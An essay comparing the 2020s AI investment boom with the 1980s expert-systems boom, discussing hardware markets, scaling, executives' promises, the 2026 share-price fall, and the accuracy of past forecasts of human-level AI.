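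A language model has already learned a great deal before a customer first uses it, so the customer can skip most of the interviewing and rule-writing that made expert systems expensive. Customers still have to check the answers. Haigh argued that, for anyone who cared about accuracy, checking ChatGPT's output against reliable sources would take more work than writing the answer from those sources. That was a fair description of the early chatbots, and for some tasks checking may still take as much work as the model saves. But customers have spent tens of billions of dollars on these products, much of it from people who can cancel at any time, which suggests that many users find them worth the trouble.

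The AI firms of the 1980s failed mainly because their products lacked general commercial use, a problem that is mostly absent in the boom of the 2020s. It is unclear whether sales will grow fast enough to repay the investment, and the hyperscalers' negative cash flow shows that they have not done so yet.

### Special hardware

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, as some AI did in the 1980s, but Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, sells far more than the makers of Lisp machines ever did. Its revenue in its most recent quarter was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. All the Lisp machines ever sold brought in perhaps $490 million, or about $1.5 billion in today's money, and Nvidia takes in that much in little more than a day.

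Revenue is only a rough guide to computing power, because the price of computing changes. Still, it shows that the special hardware now has the large market, so ordinary processors are unlikely to overtake it the way workstations overtook Lisp machines. Senator similarly notes that research laboratories bought most of the Lisp machines, whereas some of the richest companies in the world now make AI hardware and connect it to the rest of their computing.

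The risk today is that companies will build too many data centres. If somebody found a way to get the same results with a tenth of the chips, users would benefit, but the owners might not be able to repay their loans.

### Methods and scale

Unlike heuristic search and expert systems, neural networks have so far improved as researchers made them larger and trained them on more data. The improvement is regular enough for researchers to describe it with formulas called scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the computing and data used to train it.

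Haigh, who describes most of AI's history as a series of disappointments, agrees that from the 2010s onwards the surprises were "coming on the upside". But he doubted that chatbots could reason, and tested ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then wrote six variants, each changing a word or two so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six, including one in which the host had already revealed the car.

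Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was imitating familiar explanations, and that the way language models write made new ideas unlikely. His tests gave good reason to doubt the models of 2024, but later results have made his conclusion out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it, which test the logic of a proof and not how confident it sounds, and found every step valid.

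Of the earlier causes, the failure of methods to scale therefore fits the present least well. But scaling is expensive. Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that developers expected each next-generation model to cost more than $1 billion. If a method improves mainly with more computing, progress can slow because the money runs out, even if nothing is wrong with the method.

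### Promises

The boom of the 2020s most clearly resembles the earlier ones in its exaggerated promises. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within four or five years. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied that he expected it within one or two. Musk's deadline has now passed, and researchers disagree about whether current systems count as AGI.

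Researchers in the 1960s had to satisfy ARPA, while today's executives have to satisfy investors and lenders, who will get their money back only if profits grow enormously. This gives executives a reason to promise a great deal, just as Edward Feigenbaum had a financial interest in the expert systems he recommended to Congress and the public. Independent experts are more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all its panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of the AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

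Executives with a stake in the outcome can still forecast correctly, and some of these executives predicted recent progress better than their critics did. But even if the product works and sales grow quickly, the companies could be in trouble if sales fall short of what lenders were told to expect.

### Senator's comparison

Ted Senator presented the most direct comparison of the two booms at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had discussed the "AI winter" at its 1984 meeting. He sees both expert systems and language models as ways of capturing human knowledge. People wrote an expert system's knowledge by hand, so it was limited, but anyone could read the rules. A language model gets far more knowledge from the internet, but some of it is wrong, and people can hardly inspect it because it is spread over billions of numbers.

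He also measured how far one method dominates research. The number of papers at the association's main conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from one in 2022 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. In 1982 only nine papers had "expert" in the title, though the conference was much smaller then. Applications came later than research, as in the 1980s. In 2025 four of the nine papers about AI systems in regular use mentioned language models in the title, and none had before.

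Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways:

- **Disillusionment.** People's hopes were unrealistic, funding dries up, and researchers avoid the name "AI". He puts expert systems here.
- **Realism.** The boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion.** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as he thinks the internet did.

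He hopes for the second and considers it by far the most likely. He does not rule out that larger models will lead to AGI, but he is sceptical, partly because of the reception of GPT-5 in 2025. He also describes how a winter could start in a way that has no precedent in the 1970s or 1980s. Companies racing each other could release systems whose risks they do not understand and cause a disaster. Governments would then impose heavy rules, and research funding would disappear.

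Senator mainly advises researchers to be careful about what they claim. This is sensible, but it would not have saved the companies of the 1980s, because modest claims would not have made expert systems cheaper to maintain. His three endings also combine what happens to the money and to the technology. The internet falls under the third, yet its investors went through one of the worst crashes in stock-market history.

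### Falling shares and technical progress

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology companies, lost 10% in the week ending 20 November, its worst week since 2020, and its members lost more than $4 trillion in value. Turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned that month and soon returned, caused some of the fall, but Croucher argues that one company's crisis cannot explain such a broad decline.

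In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026), James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal compares the fall with the end of the internet boom in 2000. He lists how far the shares of seven technology companies dropped from their highest price of the year in both 2000 and 2026. Intel fell 60% in 2000 and 64% in 2026, Nvidia 62% and 48%, and Cisco 52% and 30%. The seven drops average 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. He chose companies that survived, so his figures for 2000 leave out those that lost everything. He adds that a recession followed the earlier crash and caused another deep fall in 2001, which had not happened this time.

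Prices can fall this far even if investors have been reasonable, according to research reported by Randall (2026) in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* For example, suppose investors want a return of 8% a year from a company whose profits they expect to grow by 5% a year for ever. A standard formula divides next year's profit by the difference between the two rates, 3%, which makes the company worth about 33 times its profit. If interest rates rise and investors want 9%, the difference becomes 4% and the company's value falls by a quarter, to 25 times profit, although its products and prospects are the same.

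Haigh expects investors to lose money even if the technology works as promised. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan made his fortune by buying the struggling lines cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. By the time Haigh wrote, its sales and profits were higher, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

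Money and progress in AI can move in different directions for a while. In 1988, federal spending on AI research was still growing although expert systems had reached their limits. The opposite happened in the week of the crash, which was an extraordinary one for AI research because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the Friday.

Progress in AI research is still connected to investment, perhaps more closely than before. Back-propagation, probability-based reasoning and speech recognition all advanced in the late 1980s and 1990s because small groups could work on them with ordinary computers. Training the largest models today takes billions of dollars, so a long fall in investment would probably slow that work. Researchers could still look for methods that need less computing, and the existing models would remain in use.

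By late 2026 AI was not in a winter. Share prices had dropped, but Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year, and Anthropic had just raised money in the largest stock offering ever.

### The track record of forecasts

Most of the forecasts that AI experts made in the 1960s were wrong, and many people conclude that today's forecasts of human-level AI shouldn't be taken very seriously either. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made the best-known attempt to test that conclusion with data, in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reduced each to a single date.

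Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect predictions of human-level AI to be poor. Experts get better at judging something when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody had yet seen human-level AI arrive. The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of those they labelled expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but late enough that nobody can prove him wrong during his career. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

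Their most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but it came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the person relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

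| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though the table does not show that any of them was right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, still repeats the mistaken result as a reason for caution about forecasts, nine years after Grace's correction.

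The fifteen failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. A prediction made in 1965 that human-level AI would take a hundred years could not have been proved wrong by 2012, so only predictions that it would come soon could be on the list.

Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 predictions in a cleaned-up version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He decided not to draw strong conclusions from the collection. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes the cleaned-up version, adds that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give a date about ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

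The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic even for this collection, all of them shorter than its median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been about 1.6%, the same as tossing six heads in a row. The first AI researchers were therefore not typical forecasters, and their mistakes are limited evidence about their successors. Later writers also make the early predictions sound worse than they were. Haigh, for example, says that in 1960 Herbert Simon predicted superhuman general intelligence within a decade, but Simon had said twenty years.

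### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

People have also underestimated AI. In the 1960s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Hubert Dreyfus called things impossible that computers now do every day, and more recent forecasters have made smaller mistakes in the same direction. In 2022, 169 people took part in a large forecasting tournament. Some were experts in the subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

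| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same improvement in language models made all four forecasts wrong, so the mistakes are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least thirty.

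The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which the experts underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks even more than the forecasters did.

Even AI enthusiasts can be too cautious in their forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI in the coming year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for technical tests were mostly close, and slightly too high for one test of programming. But they expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year, and it reached nearly twice that.

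In November 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous, very hard mathematics problems. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is 4% a year. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Events with a 4% probability sometimes happen, so this does not prove the panel wrong, but very few of its members can have expected a solution so soon.

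### Measured trends

Forecasters today have a good answer to the comparison with the 1960s, because they have something to measure. Simon and Newell had only a handful of programs to extrapolate from. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name three kinds of evidence that they think are informative: the growth of computing power, the amount companies invest, and scaling laws.

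The results so far give this answer some support. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better on average than a simple formula that continued the existing trend. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined scores from many tests into a single scale, found that continuing the earlier trend would have underestimated the most recent year's progress.

Investment is the weakest of the three. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a sign of what well-informed people believe, because investors risk their own money. But well-informed people also invested in Teknowledge and Symbolics, two of the failed AI start-ups of the 1980s.

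The measurements have problems too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI's next milestones and turned into a criticism of the data. Few records give both a model's abilities and the resources used to build it, the tests change from one version to the next, and many of the results come from a small number of sources. Sarma and colleagues add that leading tests often become too easy within two years, and that too few long-range forecasts have come due to show which forecasting methods work.

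Surveys of researchers are less steady than the trends. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the expected date of human-level AI moved later after 2016, and most surveys put it between 2040 and 2070. But in a 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Sarma and colleagues report that wording the question differently can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

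A trend can also be right while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power even sooner than he expected, but they were nowhere near human intelligence because researchers still lacked the right methods. Armstrong and Sotala describe this as the difference between "grind", which is fairly predictable because it needs only work and money, and "insight", which is not. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, and they write that mathematicians seldom even try to guess when somebody will solve such a problem.

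Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether superintelligence is beginning, now that an AI model has helped to solve the problem. The first AI researchers made a similar leap from chess to intelligence in general. The leap is better supported this time, since Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, and nobody can check a business plan or a medical diagnosis in that way.

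The failures of the 1960s are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure when human-level AI will arrive, but not to assume that it must be far away. Since 2021, most of the tested forecasts of AI capabilities have been too cautious, and routinely adding twenty years to them would have made them even less accurate.
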